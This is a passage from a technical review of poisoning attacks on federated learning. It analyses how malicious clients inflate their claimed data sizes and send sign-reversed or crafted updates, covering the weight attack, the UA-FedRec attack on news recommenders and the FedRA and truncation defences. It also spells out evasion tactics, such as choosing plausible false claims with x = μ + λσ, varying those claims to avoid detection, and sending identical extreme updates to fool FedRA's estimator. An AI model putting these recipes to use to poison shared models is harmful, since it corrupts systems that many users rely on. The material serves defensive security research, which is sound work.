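Either one client claimed 10 million samples, or 10% of the clients claimed 1 million each. In both tasks, the attackers sent back the server's current model with the sign of every parameter reversed. On MNIST, they also tried label flipping. The MNIST attackers had the following shares of the weight.

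| | Sizes trusted | Sizes truncated | Sizes ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attacker claiming 10 million | at least 99.4% | between 5% and 50% | 1% |
| Ten attackers claiming 1 million each | at least 99.4% | 50% | 10% |

Without attackers, truncation performed about as well as trusting the claimed sizes. Ignoring the sizes lowered accuracy, especially with the median. Most clients in these federations hold little data, so the unweighted median mainly reflects small clients and can lie far from the size-weighted mean.

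When the server trusted the claimed data sizes, even one attacker pushed accuracy below random guessing under all three averaging rules. The trimmed mean failed too, although it drops the most extreme values whatever their weight. One likely reason is that reversing the sign of a parameter close to zero gives another value close to zero, which easily survives the trimming and then gets the full weight of the attacker's claimed data size.

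Truncation combined with the median or the trimmed mean kept training stable in both tasks, even when 10% of clients were attackers. Portnoy and colleagues conclude that, when nobody attacks, this combination performs almost as well as trusting the claimed sizes. They plot accuracy over time but give no table of final values, so the remaining difference is hard to quantify.

### Where ignoring data sizes worked better

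Truncation did not protect the plain mean. On Shakespeare, accuracy dropped occasionally with one attacker and stayed below its normal level when 10% of clients were attackers. On MNIST, ignoring the sizes worked better than truncation in three of the four attacks on the mean; the exception was label flipping by a single client. In some of these cases, the model converged only when the sizes were ignored. A journal reviewer asked Portnoy and colleagues to explain this result, and the published version attributes it to the weight that truncation lets attackers keep, which can be close to half of the total.

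A short calculation shows how much harm half the weight can do. Let w be the current model, and suppose the honest clients send back w + g on average, where g is their update. Attackers with a share s of the weight send −w, so the plain mean produces

(1 − s)(w + g) − sw = (1 − 2s)w + (1 − s)g

With ten attackers and truncated sizes, s is one half and the first term vanishes, so each round erases everything the model had learned. This agrees with the experiment by Portnoy and colleagues, in which a model trained with truncated sizes and a plain mean completely failed to converge. If the server ignores the sizes, s is 10%, so each round keeps 80% of the old model and training can still make progress.

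With 10% attackers, ignoring sizes also did slightly better in some tests of the robust rules, including the median on Shakespeare. Attackers with just under half the weight can push a weighted median to the lowest or highest honest value. If ten of 100 clients attack an unweighted median, they can move it only to about the 44th or 56th percentile of the honest values.

Truncation therefore relies on attacks being rare. It is more accurate than ignoring sizes when there are no attackers, and Portnoy and colleagues expect the same when there are few. When attackers fill the quota α, they have α*/α times the weight they would have under equal weights, which is five times in these experiments.

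The server can reduce this factor by choosing an α* below the 50% that Portnoy and colleagues derive from what the median and the trimmed mean can tolerate. In the ten-client example, with α = 10% and α* = 30%, U* is 15. The liar's share falls from 50% to 30%, and the largest honest client's 20 samples are counted as 15.

A lower α* has little downside when attackers are very rare. *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021) argues that in large federations of phones, an attacker can realistically poison the data of at most 0.1% of clients and alter the updates of at most 0.01%. U* is always at least α*/α times the mean truncated size. With α = 0.1% and α* = 5%, a client can therefore lose weight only if its data size is more than 50 times that mean, and attackers can never have more than 5% of the weight.

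### The cost of guessing α wrongly

As with Krum, the server has to guess how many clients are malicious. Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, measured how a wrong guess affects accuracy when all clients hold the same amount of data. They divided CIFAR-10 equally among 16 clients and used a trimmed mean that drops one value at each end for every attacker the server expects. Either none or four of the clients sent random noise. The table shows the accuracy in per cent when the clients had very different mixes of classes and when they had similar ones.

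| Attackers expected | No attackers, different data | No attackers, similar data | Four attackers, different data | Four attackers, similar data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.6 | 80.2 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 51.9 | 78.3 | 11.5 | 25.7 |
| 4 | 48.5 | 77.9 | 54.6 | 75.8 |
| 7 | 43.4 | 77.9 | 43.7 | 74.0 |

Underestimating the number of attackers by one ruined the model. Overestimating it reduced accuracy only slightly when the clients had similar data, but by up to 22 percentage points when their data differed. Chen and colleagues prove that, in general, training can diverge if the server expects too few attackers, and that the guaranteed accuracy falls as the server's overestimate grows.

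Overestimating α lowers the truncation threshold and cuts the claimed sizes of more honest clients, as in the ten-client example, while underestimating it can disable the defence. Suppose the server allows for t attackers, but m > t attackers all claim the same size, far above any honest one. Truncation limits the t largest clients to a share α* of the weight. All m attackers have the same truncated size, so together they have a share of α*m/t, as long as the threshold stays above the honest sizes.

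With 100 clients, α = 10% and α* = 50%, ten attackers get 50% of the weight and 15 get 75%. If 20 attackers each claim 1 million samples and the honest clients hold 60,000 in total, the ten largest clients have 49.9% of the weight. That is within the 50% limit, so the server truncates nothing and the attackers keep 99.7%. Portnoy and colleagues never tested this, because at most 10% of the clients in their experiments were malicious and the server always used α = 10%.

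The threshold limits the attackers' share of the weight in the whole federation, but if the server samples clients for each round, their share in a single round can be much higher. In the ten-client example with α = 10%, the liar counts as 40 samples. If the server draws the liar together with honest clients that hold 1, 1, 2 and 4 samples, the liar has 40 of the 48 samples in that round, or 83%. In the version that Yi and colleagues later tested, the server sets a new threshold in every round, so that no tenth of the round's clients holds more than half of the round's samples. They found that this version's accuracy was stable under attack but lower than it could be.

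### Large clients and clients with rare data

Truncation judges a client only by its claimed size, so it treats an honest client with a lot of data the same as one that falsely claims that much. The cut wastes some of the more accurate information that large clients provide. Its effect on the model's fairness depends on who holds what data. In the seizure-prediction study of Baykara and colleagues, truncation with α = 25% and α* = 50% would reduce the largest hospital's share from 77% to 50%. The three smaller hospitals, which size weighting served badly, would gain influence. If the largest client were the only one with data on some rare condition, the same cut would make the model worse for patients with that condition.

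The robust average that follows truncation can also harm clients with rare data. In a 2021 workshop version of their paper, Portnoy and colleagues warned that the choice of α affects fairness towards clients with underrepresented data, since the server may mistake them for outliers. The journal version omits this warning.

Portnoy and colleagues considered asking clients above the threshold to train on only U of their samples, so that each client's weight would match the amount of data it used. They prefer that honest clients use all their data, because more samples give more accurate updates, so truncation limits only a client's weight.

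That amount matters when the data themselves are poisoned. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, clients that trained on more mislabelled images sent longer and more harmful updates. The paper recommends limiting the size of each client's data set as a simple and highly effective defence against untargeted data poisoning. Such a limit applies to the samples a client actually uses, which the server cannot see. Truncation needs only the reported number, so the server can apply it without the client's cooperation.

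### Claims below the threshold

With truncation, claiming 10 million samples gives a client no more weight than claiming U*. But a client that has one sample can still claim any number up to U*, and the server will count it in full. In the ten-client example with α = 20%, a client with one sample that claims 10 gets the same weight as the honest client with 20. In 2021, Shi and colleagues proposed an attack of this kind, in which clients with very little data claim about as much as everyone else.

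## 2021 to 2022: false data sizes chosen to look normal

A claim of 10 million samples stands out in almost any federation, and truncation removes most of the weight it would gain. Two papers from 2021 and 2022 studied smaller false claims, which gain each attacker less weight but look like honest reports. In the first, attackers claim exactly as many samples as honest clients hold. In the second, they claim several times the average, but much less than the largest honest clients hold.

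### The weight attack

Shi and colleagues call their method the weight attack. In their experiment, each attacker holds 100 images and each honest client 2,500, but all clients report the same data size. The server therefore cannot tell from the reports which clients are malicious. Truncation does not help here, because capping the reported sizes at any threshold still leaves them all the same.

The attackers falsify only their data sizes. They train on their 100 images and send the resulting update, which is poor but not poisoned. *Free-riders in Federated Learning* (Lin, Du and Liu, 2019) describes similar clients, which have no data and make up updates to collect a reward. A lazy client could behave as these attackers do without meaning any harm, especially if the server pays clients by data size.

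The experiment used CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, of which four, six, eight or ten were attackers. Shi and colleagues shuffled the images before distributing them, so the data were IID. They tested Multi-Krum, the coordinate-wise median, FABA and Zeno. FABA discards updates that lie far from the mean of all updates. Zeno needs a small set of clean data on the server. It scores each update by how much the update should reduce the model's error on these data, minus a penalty for the update's length, and drops the updates with the lowest scores.

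Four attackers lowered the accuracy of all four rules, Zeno's slightly more than the others'. With six attackers, Multi-Krum and FABA lost much more accuracy, while the median and Zeno reached about 52%. Going from six to eight attackers hurt every rule except Zeno. With ten, Multi-Krum and FABA did not converge and got only 20% of the test images right, where guessing would get 10%. The median and Zeno were still 10% below the accuracy without attackers. (Ten attackers are more than Krum's proof allows, which is eight out of 20.)

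Shi and colleagues also compared the weight attack with two older attacks, using eight attackers against Multi-Krum and FABA. The weight attack reduced accuracy by 20%, while label flipping and an attack in which malicious clients multiply their trained model by −4 reduced it by 2% to 5%.

### Whether the false claims did the damage

These results do not show that lying about data size did any harm. In every run, all updates had the same weight, as they would under any rule that ignores data size. A client that truthfully reported 100 images would have had as much influence as one that claimed 2,500. The experiment therefore measures the effect of giving poorly trained updates the same weight as good ones. Shi and colleagues describe no run in which the server used data sizes and the attackers reported theirs truthfully.

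The runs could also represent a server that weighs clients by data size and believes the attackers. The lie then matters a great deal, because it multiplies each attacker's claimed data size by 25. The table compares the weight the attackers had with their share of the images, which would have been their weight if they had told the truth. The last column uses the variance formula σ²/q to give the number of pooled images that would leave as much noise as the equally weighted average.

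| Attackers | Images held by all clients | Attackers' share of images | Attackers' share of weight | Pooled images with the same noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40,400 | 1.0% | 20% | 8,600 |
| 6 | 35,600 | 1.7% | 30% | 6,100 |
| 8 | 30,800 | 2.6% | 40% | 4,700 |
| 10 | 26,000 | 3.8% | 50% | 3,800 |

With eight attackers, equal weights waste about 85% of the information in the clients' data, whereas excluding the attackers would waste less than 3%. So false claims of this kind could do real damage under a rule that trusts claimed sizes, even without a poisoned update. But none of the four rules in the experiment trusted claimed sizes, and a rule that ignores sizes would cause the same damage if the clients with 100 images were honest.

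Some of the accuracy loss may also come from missing data, because attackers replace honest clients. If all 20 clients held 2,500 images in the run without attackers, they had 50,000 in total, the whole CIFAR-10 training set. With eight attackers, 30,800 remain. Multi-Krum and FABA should easily discard the models from an older attack that multiplies them by −4, leaving only the 12 honest clients' 30,000 images, and accuracy fell by at most 5% in that case. Missing data therefore probably explains only a small part of the 20% loss under the weight attack.

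Multi-Krum may have made matters worse. In one pass through its data, a client with 100 images takes 1/25 as many training steps as one with 2,500, so its update is probably much shorter. Short updates all lie close to zero, and so to each other, while longer ones are more scattered. Multi-Krum selects the updates with the lowest total distance to their nearest neighbours. With 20 clients and ten expected attackers, it counts the eight nearest, and each attacker has nine other attackers nearby. All ten attackers can then have lower totals than any honest client. If Multi-Krum averages the ten updates with the lowest totals, it discards every honest update, and the model learns only from the attackers' 1,000 images.

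This would account for the failure to converge, and it fits Shi and colleagues' explanation that Multi-Krum and FABA tend to exclude updates far from the overall distribution. It would also explain why Zeno did better when there were many attackers. A short update improves the model only a little, so it gets a low score however many similar updates there are. Shi and colleagues consider testing updates on clean data the most direct way to detect the attack, although the server first has to obtain such data.

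### UA-FedRec, an attack on news recommendation

To isolate the effect of a false data size, an experiment must weigh clients by data size and compare the same updates with and without the false size. Yi, Yao and colleagues made this comparison in their paper on the *UA-FedRec* attack, which they published in February 2022 and presented in 2023 at KDD, a data-mining conference. Jingwei Yi was also the lead author of the paper that introduced the FedRA defence.

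UA-FedRec is an untargeted attack on a news recommendation model with two main parts. The news model turns each headline into a list of numbers, called its representation, so that articles which interest the same readers get similar representations. The user model combines the representations of the articles a person has clicked on into a single representation of that person. The system compares this with a new article's representation to predict whether the person will click on the article. Each client is one reader, whose clicks stay on the device.

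The attack has three components. Malicious clients train the news model to move the representations of similar articles apart and those of dissimilar articles together. They estimate the honest update to the user model from the data on their own devices, then shift every parameter the opposite way by up to four standard deviations. They also report a false data size, which increases the weight of both parts of the update.

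### The formula for a plausible claim

The attacker first looks up how many samples each of the clients it controls really holds. With μ for the mean of these numbers and σ for their standard deviation, every malicious client then claims

x = μ + λσ

where the inflation factor λ lies between 0 and 4. Yi and colleagues used λ = 3. The formula requires no knowledge of other clients' data, only that the attacker's own clients are a fair sample of the federation. If the attacker controls only a few clients, it will probably miss the rare large ones, underestimate σ and claim less than it could.

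The experiments tested the attack on two sets of reading histories. MIND comes from six weeks of anonymised Microsoft News website logs, and Feeds from a month of use of Microsoft's news app. In both, attackers made up 1% of the clients, or 500 on MIND and 100 on Feeds. The standard deviations in the table follow from the formula, and the shares of the weight are calculated as if each honest client held the average amount of data.

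| | MIND | Feeds |
|---|---|---|
| Mean data size | 3.14 | 23.35 |
| Standard deviation | about 3 | about 45 |
| Largest data size | 62 | 691 |
| Claim at λ = 3 | 12 | 159 |
| Claim divided by mean | 3.8 | 6.8 |
| Attackers' share of weight, truthful | 1% | 1% |
| Attackers' share of weight, λ = 3 | 3.7% | 6.4% |

The server samples 50 clients per round, so about 60% of rounds include no attacker. In a round with one attacker, the false claim raises the attacker's weight from 2% to about 7% on MIND and 12% on Feeds.

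Dividing the formula by μ gives the factor by which a false claim multiplies an average client's weight, before the small effect of the claim on the total:

x/μ = 1 + λσ/μ

If all clients hold the same amount of data, σ is zero and the attacker gains nothing. The more uneven the data sizes, the larger σ is relative to μ, and the more weight the attacker can gain at the same λ. Attackers can therefore gain the most from plausible false sizes in the federations that would be hurt most by ignoring data sizes.

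### Why long-tailed sizes hide a lie

In long-tailed federations, honest clients often hold far more data than the mean, so a server cannot reliably detect false claims by looking for unusually large ones. The largest client in MIND is about 20 standard deviations above the mean, and the largest in Feeds is about 15 above. If data sizes followed a bell curve, only about one honest client in 740 would be more than three standard deviations above the mean, and a claim ten standard deviations above it would almost certainly be false.

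If the server on MIND rejected every claimed data size above 12, it would lose its largest honest clients, whose updates are the least noisy, and still accept all the attackers. A lower limit would exclude more honest clients, and attackers who guessed the limit could reduce λ to stay below it.

A log-normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation can approximate the data sizes on MIND. Under this approximation, about 2% of clients (roughly 900 of 50,000) would hold more than 12 samples, compared with 500 attackers. The top tenth of clients, including attackers, would account for about a third of the claimed samples. Truncation with the settings from Portnoy and colleagues' experiments allows this group up to half of the weight, so it would leave every claim unchanged.

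The attack leaves one clue, which is that all malicious clients claim the same data size. In the log-normal approximation, about 240 honest clients on MIND would hold exactly 12 samples, and another 500 malicious clients would claim to. On Feeds, about two honest clients would hold exactly 159 samples, and 100 malicious clients would claim to. A server that recorded claims over many rounds could notice such a spike, even though each claim looks normal by itself. The attackers could easily avoid detection by varying their claims around x. None of the defences that Yi and colleagues tested checks for patterns in the claimed sizes.

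### How much damage the attack did

Yi and colleagues measured recommendation quality by AUC, the probability that the model ranks an article the reader clicked on above one the reader did not. They report it as a percentage, so guessing scores 50. They tested two recommendation models, NRMS and LSTUR, and repeated each experiment five times. Without a defence, the server averaged the updates, weighted by claimed data size as in FedAvg, and applied the average with an optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter.

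On MIND, the attack reduced the AUC of NRMS from 66.73 to 55.81, removing about two thirds of the model's advantage over random guessing (an AUC of 50). The table gives the AUC of both models before and after the attack, without a defence and with two robust rules.

| | No defence | Norm bounding | Multi-Krum |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRMS on MIND | 66.73 → 55.81 | 66.92 → 57.00 | 65.80 → 60.30 |
| LSTUR on MIND | 66.67 → 54.33 | 66.75 → 55.24 | 65.94 → 59.87 |
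| NRMS on Feeds | 65.05 → 58.96 | 64.97 → 59.73 | 62.51 → 61.02 |
| LSTUR on Feeds | 65.17 → 59.36 | 65.22 → 61.83 | 62.86 → 61.70 |

Norm bounding helped little, especially on MIND. UA-FedRec limits the length of its news-model updates to the honest mean plus a few standard deviations, as it does with its claimed data sizes, so any bound loose enough for honest clients leaves most of each malicious update intact. Norm bounding then weighs the updates by claimed data size, which gives the false claims their full effect.

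Multi-Krum ignores data sizes, so false ones don't affect it. The attack still lowered the AUC of NRMS on MIND by 5.5 points under Multi-Krum, compared with 9.9 under norm bounding, so a large part of the damage comes from the malicious updates themselves. The 4.4-point difference can't be attributed to the false sizes alone, because Multi-Krum also discards some of the updates.

Older attacks did less damage with the same 1% of malicious clients. Against NRMS on MIND without a defence, label flipping left the AUC almost unchanged at 66.69, the attack of Fang and colleagues lowered it to 62.92, and LIE lowered it to 59.52. Yi and colleagues credit UA-FedRec's advantage partly to the inflated data sizes and partly to updates designed for news recommendation, but this comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. In the FedRA paper, Yi and colleagues later combined inflated sizes with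 older attacks on image and text classification, and varied λ. They called the combination of a poisoned update and an inflated size a quantity-enhanced attack.

### Removing one component at a time

In an ablation study, Yi and colleagues removed each component of UA-FedRec in turn. Without the false data sizes, the attack was weaker on both MIND and Feeds, which they attribute to FedAvg's weighting by data size. Removing the attack on the news model also weakened UA-FedRec. Removing the attack on the user model made only a small difference, because a user model cannot infer readers' interests from corrupted article representations anyway.

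In the ablation, the malicious clients still attack both parts of the model and only the reported sizes change, a control that the weight attack lacked. The results show that a false size increases the damage even when it is well within the range of honest ones. However, Yi and colleagues present the results as charts without stating the values, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its magnitude.

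They also varied the number of attackers from 0.1% to 10% of the clients. More attackers did more damage, but 0.1% was enough for an effective attack. On MIND, 0.1% is 50 clients, and a server that samples 50 of 50,000 clients per round would select one of them only about once in 20 rounds.

This share is much smaller than the 20% to 50% in the experiments on the weight attack, but it may still be more than most attackers can manage. Yi and colleagues consider up to 1% reasonable for a recommendation service with millions of users. The limit of 0.01% in *Back to the Drawing Board* is a hundred times lower, and the UA-FedRec experiments did not include a share that low.

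The attackers also need to know some of the headlines to find similar and dissimilar articles. Headlines are public, and attackers who knew only 10% of the articles in MIND still reduced the AUC of NRMS to 56.02.

### What the defences cost when nobody attacks

Yi and colleagues tested five robust rules before the attack experiments and kept only norm bounding and Multi-Krum. The other three made the recommendations much worse even without attackers. The table gives the AUC of NRMS when all clients are honest.

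| | MIND | Feeds |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 66.72 | 65.05 |
| Norm bounding | 66.92 | 64.97 |
| Multi-Krum | 65.80 | 62.51 |
| Trimmed mean | 63.64 | 61.31 |
| Krum | 56.97 | 62.15 |
| Median | 56.05 | 60.56 |

On MIND, the median scores 56.05 with no attackers, which is about as bad as the 55.81 scored under attack with no defence. This is probably partly because the average client has only three samples, and the median is least accurate when clients hold so little data. Krum does badly because it discards 49 of the 50 updates in each round.

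The results also suggest that ignoring data sizes does more harm when the sizes are more uneven. Multi-Krum lowered the AUC by 0.9 points on MIND and by 2.5 on Feeds, where the sizes are more uneven. The comparison is rough, since the data sets differ in other ways too. On Feeds, the defence lowered the AUC more than the attack did, which took off only another 1.5 points. Multi-Krum still helped under attack, because the AUC without a defence fell to 58.96, two points lower than with it.

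Norm bounding barely reduces performance when there are no attackers, because it still weights updates by data size. To limit the effect of false claims as well, Yi and colleagues suggest making robust rules account for data sizes, so that the server can restrict the influence of updates with large claimed sizes. Their May 2022 method, FedRA, judges each update together with its claimed data size.

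## 2022 to 2023: FedRA, a filter that judges updates and claimed data sizes together

A client that really holds 2,000 samples should send a much more precise update than one that holds 20. FedRA uses this difference to detect clients that misreport their data sizes. In each round, the server gives every client a score based on its update and its claimed data size. It discards the updates from the clients with the highest scores and averages the rest, weighted by claimed size. Yi and colleagues revised the method in 2023 and added a proof that covers false data sizes.

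### How far apart two honest updates should lie

Since each parameter of an honest update has variance σ²/q, the difference between two independent honest updates has variance σ²/qᵢ + σ²/qⱼ. FedRA starts from a lemma that turns this into a bound on the expected distance between them:

E‖gᵢ − gⱼ‖₁ ≤ √(2 ln 2) · √((qᵢ + qⱼ)/(qᵢqⱼ)) · ‖σ‖₁

Here ‖gᵢ − gⱼ‖₁ is the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences over all parameters, and ‖σ‖₁ is the sum of the parameters' standard deviations. The constant √(2 ln 2) is about 1.18. The lemma assumes that clients' data are IID, that extremely large gradients are rare, and that an update is a single gradient over all the client's data, although in practice clients take many steps.

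The second square root is 0.316 for two clients with 20 samples each and 0.032 for two clients with 2,000 each, so the larger clients' updates should be ten times closer together. For one client of each size it is 0.225, so their updates should be only 29% closer together than those of two small clients, because most of the distance comes from the smaller client's noise.

### The score

FedRA divides each distance by the part of the bound that depends on the data sizes:

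Q(i, j) = √(qᵢqⱼ/(qᵢ + qⱼ)) · ‖gᵢ − gⱼ‖₁

Two honest clients should have about the same Q whatever their sizes, so a high value suggests a false claim, a poisoned update or both. The score of client i is

s(i) = qᵢ^γ · (sum of Q(i, j) over the neighbours j of client i)

where γ is a constant of at most 0.5 that the server chooses. As in Krum, only the nearest n − m̃ − 2 neighbours count, where n is the number of clients and m̃ the number of attackers the server expects. FedRA selects them by Q instead of plain distance.

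When the number of attackers per round is fixed, the server keeps the n − m̃ − 1 clients with the lowest scores, or 44 of 50 if it expects five attackers. When the number varies, the server uses an estimator to determine how many clients to remove. It then applies the FedAvg formula to the remaining clients.

FedRA does not cap the claimed sizes of the clients it keeps, so a single attacker that passes the filter can do a lot of damage. If 43 honest clients with 20 samples each pass along with one attacker that claims 2,000, the attacker has 2,000 of the 2,860 claimed samples, or 70% of the weight. Truncation would limit the damage even without identifying the attacker.

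### What a false claim does to the score

Suppose a client with 20 samples claims 2,000, and its neighbour has 20. The false claim raises the size factor in Q from √10 (3.16) to √19.8 (4.45), a factor of only 1.41. No claim, however large, could raise it by more than a factor of √2.

The increase is 7.1 times if the neighbour has 2,000 samples, but only 1.02 times if the neighbour has one. In the log-normal distribution that Yi and colleagues used for MNIST, about two thirds of the clients would hold a single image. Few neighbours can therefore expose a false claim, and the server ignores some of those that expose it best, because it drops the largest values of Q before adding up the rest.

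Most of the increase in a liar's score has to come from the factor qᵢ^γ. Raising a claim from 20 to 2,000 multiplies this factor by 1.58 at γ = 0.1 and by 10 at γ = 0.5, but the factor is just as high for an honest client that really has 2,000 samples. The table gives expected scores relative to that of an honest client with 20 samples, when all neighbours also have 20. The liar sends the honest update from its 20 samples.

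| | γ = 0 | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest client with 2,000 samples | 1 | 1.58 | 10 |
| Client with 20 samples that claims 2,000 | 1.41 | 2.23 | 14.1 |

The liar's score is 1.41 times the honest large client's in every column. Raising γ makes large claims riskier but does not help the server tell true claims from false ones. Only the distances help with that, and they help more if the update is poisoned. An update shifted by one standard deviation of a 20-sample client's noise is ordinary for a client that claims 20 samples, but a client with 2,000 samples would almost never shift that far, because its noise is ten times smaller.

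### The price for honest clients with a lot of data

The first version of the paper explains the factor qᵢ^γ by the noise that a client adds to the average. If the server multiplies each update by the client's data size and sums the results, a client with q samples contributes a variance of q²·σ²/q = qσ², so larger clients add more noise. This explanation holds if the server takes larger steps when the selected clients have more data. But FedRA divides the sum by the total data size, so an honest client with more data makes the average less noisy.

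The largest MNIST client, with 6,820 images, gets a penalty factor 2.4 times that of a client with one image at γ = 0.1, and 83 times at γ = 0.5. With no attackers and γ at 0.5, a server that still removes six of 50 clients would remove the six with the most images if honest clients' distances are close to what the lemma predicts. In a typical round drawn from the log-normal distribution, these six would hold more than four fifths of the images.

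Removing one client more than the expected number of attackers makes this problem worse. Even if the scores identify all five attackers, the sixth client removed is honest, and is probably a large one because of the penalty. With the estimator, FedRA does not remove this extra client, which may be one reason it was slightly more accurate on CIFAR-10 in the tests with a varying number of attackers.

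### Estimating the number of attackers in a round

When a server samples clients at random, the number of attackers varies from round to round, following a hypergeometric distribution. In Yi and colleagues' MNIST experiments, a tenth of the 3,025 clients were malicious and the server sampled 50 per round. The average round had five attackers, but more than a third of rounds had six or more. In those rounds, a server that always removed five clients would let at least one attacker through.

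FedRA's estimator tries every possible number m̃ of attackers. For each m̃, it assigns the m̃ highest scores to attackers and the rest to honest clients, then fits a bell curve to each group. It chooses the m̃ that makes the observed scores most likely, taking into account how probable each m̃ was beforehand.

The formula is simpler than it looks. The terms for the scores' squared deviations from their group means always add up to (n − 2)/2 when both groups have at least two clients, because the server estimates the variances from those same scores. They cannot affect the choice, which leaves

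ln P(m̃) − (n − m̃) ln σ_b − m̃ ln σ_m

where P is the hypergeometric probability, and σ_b and σ_m are the standard deviations of the lower and the higher scores. The best split makes both groups narrow.

Suppose 45 honest clients have scores around 1 and five attackers have scores around 2.2, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each group. Without P, which changes little here, the correct split has a value of 115. Moving one attacker into the honest group lowers the value to 83, because it doubles the spread of the honest scores. Moving an honest client with a score of 1.2 into the malicious group instead lowers it only to 108. In this example, the filter seems more likely to count too many attackers than too few.

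The first version of the paper reports that, in practice too, the estimator often removed more clients than there were attackers. Yi and colleagues suggest that this happens when the scores do not form two clearly separated bell curves, such as with label flipping on MNIST. For the revision, they plotted the scores after 1,000 rounds with λ = 10, and the two groups did look roughly like separate bell curves. With claims that large, the penalty factor itself helps raise the attackers' scores.

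The formulas are also undefined for groups of fewer than two clients, because the variance of a single score is zero divided by zero and an empty group has no mean. With 10% attackers, only about 3% of rounds have fewer than two attackers. With 0.1%, almost every round does, so the estimator would need a separate rule for these rounds.

Another problem is that the value of a split grows without limit as the spread of one group goes to zero, a familiar weakness of fitting several bell curves to data. Two attackers could send the same extreme update with the same claim and both get the same top score. A split that labels only these two as attackers then has σ_m = 0, and the server chooses it however many other attackers have lower scores. The server can prevent this by setting a minimum spread, but Yi and colleagues don't mention one.

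### What the server has to know in advance

The hypergeometric probabilities require the total number of clients and the number of malicious ones. The server also uses these numbers to choose how many neighbours count in the score. The estimator adapts to chance variation between rounds, but it still relies on a guess at how many clients in the whole federation are malicious. In their experiments, Yi and colleagues gave the server the true number. Since the score depends on the estimate m̃, the server could recompute the scores with each new estimate, but Yi and colleagues found that one pass was good enough.

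Preparing every round for the worst case would also require knowing how many clients are malicious. Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, derive a condition under which, with high probability, no round of training contains more attackers than the averaging rule can tolerate. Under this condition, for 10,000 rounds of 50 clients with 10% attackers overall, the server must prepare for 20 attackers per round to reach a probability of 99%.

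That would be four times the average number. Chen and colleagues prove that the best possible guarantee on a rule's squared error is proportional to

f̂/(n − f − f̂)

where f is the true number of attackers and f̂ the number the rule is built to tolerate. With five attackers among 50 clients, this is 0.125 for f̂ = 5 and 0.8 for f̂ = 20, which is 6.4 times as much. An estimate for each round can avoid most of this loss if it is accurate. Their result concerns rules that count clients equally. When the server uses claimed sizes, underestimating by one can cost much more, as the attacker with 70% of the weight shows.

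### What "size-robust" means

Yi and colleagues call a rule quantity-robust, or size-robust, if every update g that it selects, with claimed data size q, satisfies

E[√q · ‖g − μ‖₁] ≤ K

where μ is the true mean update and K does not depend on the attackers' updates or claims. Honest clients meet this condition with K = √(2 ln 2)·‖σ‖₁, because their errors shrink at least as fast as 1/√q. A selected attacker must meet it too, so the more data it claims, the closer its update has to be to the truth.

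The definition limits how much one selected attacker can distort the average. If the other selected clients hold H samples, the attacker's weight is q/(H + q) and its expected error is at most K/√q. Its expected contribution to the error of the average is then at most

K√q/(H + q)

which is largest when the attacker claims as much data as all the others together. With H = 900, an attacker that claims 900 samples can do up to 3.4 times as much damage as one that claims 20. At 2,000 the factor is 3.2, and at 200,000 it is less than one half. Lying still pays under a size-robust rule, but the gain is small and very large claims are counterproductive.

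### The proof that FedRA is size-robust

The proof concerns the client with the lowest score. It assumes γ = 0.5, IID data and at most (n − 2)/2 attackers in the round. If g is this client's update, q its claimed size, and ḡ the size-weighted average of its honest neighbours' updates, then

E[√q · ‖g − ḡ‖₁] ≤ A·B·‖σ‖₁

where A depends only on the number of clients n and the number of attackers m:

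A = √(2 ln 2)·(n − m) + m·√(2 ln(2(n − m)))

The printed formula for B is incomplete. It has a "min" over the honest clients with nothing after it. Working through the argument suggests that the missing term is √qᵢ, which gives

B = (largest honest size + 1) · √(smallest honest size) / S

where S is the total data size of the n − m − 2 smallest honest clients. No false claim appears in A or B.

This bounds the distance from the selected update to the average of its honest neighbours, which may itself be wrong. To bound the distance to the true mean μ, Yi and colleagues add the condition that every false claim is smaller than S. Then

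E[√q · ‖g − μ‖₁] ≤ (A·B + C)·‖σ‖₁

with C = √(2 ln(2(n − m))) + √(2 ln 2). The condition is there because the honest average has a limited precision of its own. If the honest neighbours hold S samples, their average has an error of the order of 1/√S. Multiplied by √q, this error stays below a fixed limit only if q is at most about S.

With 50 clients, five attackers and 20 samples per honest client, A is 68, B is 0.11 and C is 4.2. The lowest-scoring client's size-adjusted error can then be about ten times the limit for an honest client. This guarantee does not depend on what attackers claim, but it is much weaker in long-tailed rounds, where data sizes matter most. If the largest honest client has 1,000 images, the smallest has one and S is 120, then B is 8.3 and the factor rises from about ten to several hundred.

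S also seems too large. A malicious client can have up to m − 1 accomplices among its n − m − 2 neighbours, which leaves as few as n − 2m − 1 honest ones. With 50 clients and five attackers, there could be only 39 honest neighbours, but the formula uses 43. Using the smaller group would weaken the bound but would not make it depend on false claims.

### The wrong value of γ

All the experiments used γ = 0.1, but the proof needs γ = 0.5. The reason is visible in one step. For a client with claimed size q and an honest neighbour with size qⱼ,

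qⱼ√q · ‖g − gⱼ‖₁ = √(qⱼ(q + qⱼ)) · Q

The proof has to limit the left side. For large q, the square root on the right grows in proportion to √q, so the score limits the error only if it contains a factor of √q, which it does when γ = 0.5. With γ = 0.1, the same argument leaves a factor of q^0.4 in the bound, so a client that inflates its claim a hundredfold multiplies its permitted error by 6.3. The proof then no longer shows that the rule is size-robust.

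The difference affects how much damage an attacker can do. With H = 900 and γ = 0.5, claiming 2,000 samples instead of 20 raises the limit on an attacker's contribution by 3.2 times. With the factor q^0.4, the limit rises by 20 times. An actual attack may fall far short of these upper limits, but they show that an attacker who knows the formula has more to gain at γ = 0.1. In Yi and colleagues' threat model, attackers do not know which averaging rule the server uses.

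A server that follows the proof and sets γ to 0.5 heavily penalises honest clients with large datasets. The experiments support a different value of γ.

### False claims larger than the proof allows

The condition that false claims stay below S is also hard to meet. Yi and colleagues do not check whether their experiments meet it, but their published data sizes allow a rough check. The table compares the claims x = μ + λσ with the amount of data that 43 average clients hold. MIND is the collection of news reading histories from the UA-FedRec experiments, but here the clients classify articles by topic.

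| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | MIND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean data size | 19.77 | 16.05 | 24.68 |
| Standard deviation | 179.28 | 200.14 | 299.61 |
| Data of 43 average clients | 850 | 690 | 1,061 |
| Claim at λ = 1 | 199 | 216 | 324 |
| Claim at λ = 2 | 378 | 416 | 624 |
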